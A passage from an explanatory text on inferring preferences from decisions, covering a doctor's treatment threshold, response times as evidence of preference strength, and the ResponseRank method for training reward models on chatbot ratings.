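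If the doctor treats the patient, the expected loss is (1 − q) × c. Otherwise, it is q × (1 − c). Treatment is better when (1 − q) × c is less than q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q > c, so the doctor should treat every patient whose risk is above c. A doctor whose threshold is 10% considers missing a heart attack nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

An analyst who knows each patient's risk can find c by looking for the point where the decisions change. Let p be the density of patients near the threshold, so that a fraction p × ε of them have a risk within ε above it, and the same fraction within ε below it. To estimate c to within ε, the analyst needs to see at least one patient in each of these two groups. The chance that m patients include nobody from a given group is at most e^(−mpε), so the chance of missing either is at most 2e^(−mpε). Setting this equal to an acceptable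 failure probability δ gives

m = ln(2/δ) / (pε).

If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and about 185 patients are enough to estimate c to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs ten times as many patients. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor if the analyst can't choose which patients to observe. An analyst who could choose them could halve the range of possible thresholds with each patient, and would need only five.

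If every patient arrived with a perfectly accurate test result, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would treat the patients who were having heart attacks and nobody else, whatever the value of c. No number of decisions would then reveal c, for the same reason that choices between guaranteed outcomes don't reveal an attitude to risk.

### Doctors who ignore information

Real doctors don't always make the best use of what they know. Laidlaw and Russell model this by assuming that a doctor considers only some decision rules and picks the best of those. For example, a doctor in a hurry might look only at pulse and blood pressure, but use them as well as possible. The table shows two decisions by such a doctor.

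| Patient | Risk given all the data | Risk given pulse and blood pressure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 8% | Not treated |
| Ben | 2% | 15% | Treated |

No threshold on the full risk explains these decisions, because the doctor treated Ben but not Anna. If the analyst knows which data the doctor used, the decisions fit a threshold between 8% and 15%. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the formula for the number of patients still holds in this case, with p measuring how common patients are near the threshold on the doctor's own scale of risk. Their proof requires that raising c never leads the doctor to treat someone who would have gone untreated at a lower c.

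If the analyst doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, they have to look for a set of data and a threshold that together explain all the decisions. This takes more patients, and the number grows like 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks, so halving the error takes about four times as many instead of twice as many. The method also requires a condition that keeps the analyst from confusing one set of data with another. Any wrong set that almost reproduces the doctor's decisions must also almost reproduce the decisions the doctor would make with a slightly different c. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which this condition fails and no number of observed decisions is enough to find c.

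This error differs from the random mistakes in the Boltzmann model. A doctor who ignores Anna's other test results will turn her away every time, so bounded accuracy is false in her case, and observing the decision again would show the same mistake. The analyst can still find the doctor's true preference, because the doctor makes good use of the data they do look at. Laidlaw and Russell consider such a doctor more realistic than one who randomly refuses to treat people who are clearly having heart attacks.

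Doctors sometimes make mistakes, however, and the method as they describe it doesn't allow for any. If a doctor makes a random mistake with 1% of patients, about 84% of samples of 185 patients will contain at least one mistake, and then usually no threshold will fit every decision. Robertson and colleagues assume only that the doctor's chance of treating a patient rises with the patient's risk, and they look for the risk at which the doctor treats half of patients. This is the doctor's true threshold if the doctor is right more often than not at every other level of risk.

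They tested their approach with simulated doctors who judged real breast-cancer cases using a random subset of the available measurements. After 15 or 30 cases, the average error in the threshold was 0.05 to 0.06 when the analyst chose the cases, and 0.16 to 0.20 when the analyst only observed.

Inverse decision theory also assumes that the analyst knows the true risks and that the doctor minimises expected cost. Suppose a doctor treats patients above a perceived risk of 10%, but perceives a 5% risk as 10%. An analyst who doesn't know this will put the threshold at 5% and conclude that the doctor regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is nine. Decisions under uncertainty make it easier to measure a trade-off, but the analyst still has to assume something about how people turn evidence into beliefs.

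### How quickly people choose

People usually take longer to decide when two options seem nearly equal, so response times can help an analyst who doesn't want to assume that the noise is symmetric. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer et al., 2021) shows that without this assumption, choices alone reveal nothing about which option has the higher average utility, and proves that response times can reveal it.

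Suppose a person chooses between x and y many times. They pick whichever seems better at the time, and the larger the difference in utility they perceive, the faster they answer. If, for every time limit, they have picked x within that limit at least as often as y, then x has at least as high an average utility as y. The analyst can conclude this without knowing how much faster the person answers when the perceived difference is larger.

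The table shows how this works for a person who picks x 60 times and y 40 times. The last two rows give two possible patterns for the choices of y.

| Choices made within | 1 second | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 35 | 52 | 60 |
| y, if the person picks it slowly | 5 | 15 | 28 | 40 |
| y, if the person picks it quickly | 25 | 36 | 39 | 40 |

If the person picks y slowly, x is ahead at every time limit, so x is better on average. If the person picks y quickly, y is ahead at one and two seconds. The person may then strongly prefer y on some occasions and only slightly prefer x on others, so the condition doesn't determine which is better on average.

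The argument has four steps:

1. Larger perceived differences produce faster answers, so an answer within a given time means that the perceived difference was at least a certain size. Call this size v.
2. The share of occasions on which the person picks x within that time is therefore the share on which x seems better by at least v. The same is true of y.
3. If x is ahead at every time limit, then for every v the person perceives an advantage of at least v for x at least as often as for y.
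4. The average advantage that the person perceives for x, counting zero when y seems better, is the sum of these shares over all values of v. It is therefore at least as large as the average advantage perceived for y, and the average difference can't favour y.

With no time limit, the condition requires the person to pick x at least half the time. Response times can therefore confirm that the more popular option is better or cast doubt on it, but this test can't show that the less popular option is better. In the earlier example, the person picks the sure payment over the lottery 60% of the time, but the largest differences all favour the lottery. The fastest choices are therefore all for the lottery, and the test is inconclusive.

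Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the condition always holds for the better option if the noise is symmetric, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With enough data, an analyst who accepts that model therefore loses nothing by using response times instead. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) extends the approach to other properties of the distribution of preferences, and shows that what the analyst can learn depends on the assumed link between speed and strength of preference.

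### Ranking options that nobody has compared

Response times can reveal more if the analyst assumes symmetric noise. In the earlier yardstick example, the person picks X over the yardstick 80% of the time and Y over it only 65% of the time, but an analyst who assumes only bounded accuracy can't tell from this whether X or Y is better.

The analyst can instead record the time by which the person has picked X on half of all occasions, and do the same for Y. Suppose this time is 2 seconds for X and 1.6 seconds for Y. Y is then better, although the person picks it over the yardstick less often.

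This works because symmetric noise makes the perceived difference larger than the true one half the time. Those occasions produce the fastest choices of X, and the slowest of these choices takes as long as a choice based on the true difference would. So 2 seconds corresponds to the true difference between X and the yardstick, and 1.6 seconds to the larger difference between Y and the yardstick.

The method has predicted real choices well. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that it correctly predicted 81% of snack choices that the analysts hadn't used to infer the preferences. They then applied it to two sets of choices between gambles, and it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices. Standard models, which assume a formula for both the noise and the utility of money, predicted at most 60% and 59%.

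These models may have done worse because their formula for utility was wrong, rather than their formula for noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from response times. The response-time method also lost its advantage when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each option instead of which one they would choose more often. For that task, the method has to assume, as the standard models do, that the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

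All these results require people to make the same choice many times, because the analyst needs to know how response times are distributed for each pair. Ranking X and Y also requires the link between perceived difference and speed to be the same for both pairs. If Y's description is longer, it will take longer to read, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that Y is worse.

### Response times in reward models

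Raters of chatbot answers usually judge each pair only once, and some read faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use response times despite this. It compares times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same rater. If a rater took 10 seconds over one pair and 40 seconds over another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair a larger difference in reward. It uses only the order of the times, so the analyst doesn't need to know how much an extra 30 seconds should change that difference.

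In simulations where raters erred about 8% of the time, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy. But real response times from MultiPref, the set of chatbot comparisons that Jha analysed, didn't improve the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the raters also had to fill in other ratings and explain their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision.

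Agreement between raters worked better as a sign of strength. The researchers treated a preference as stronger when more of MultiPref's four raters agreed on it. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points compared with a Bradley-Terry fit. It also matched the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. A developer who normally collects one judgment per pair would have to pay for extra judgments to measure agreement.

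Kaufmann and colleagues assume only that, within each group, a stronger signal means a stronger preference. This is still a substantial assumption. Raters who click quickly because they are bored will seem to have strong preferences. If the analyst measures strength by agreement, raters with firm but opposite tastes will seem to have weak preferences. ResponseRank also still uses a noise formula, because it fits the order of the pairs with the usual extension of Luce's rule to full rankings.

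Analysts also can't use response times to detect a mistake that most people make quickly. If the 60% of raters who pick a confident but wrong answer in the earlier example decide faster than the rest, the wrong answer may be ahead at every time limit, and the analyst will conclude that it has the higher average utility. The proof assumes that errors average zero, but a persuasive wrong answer shifts everyone's errors in the same direction.
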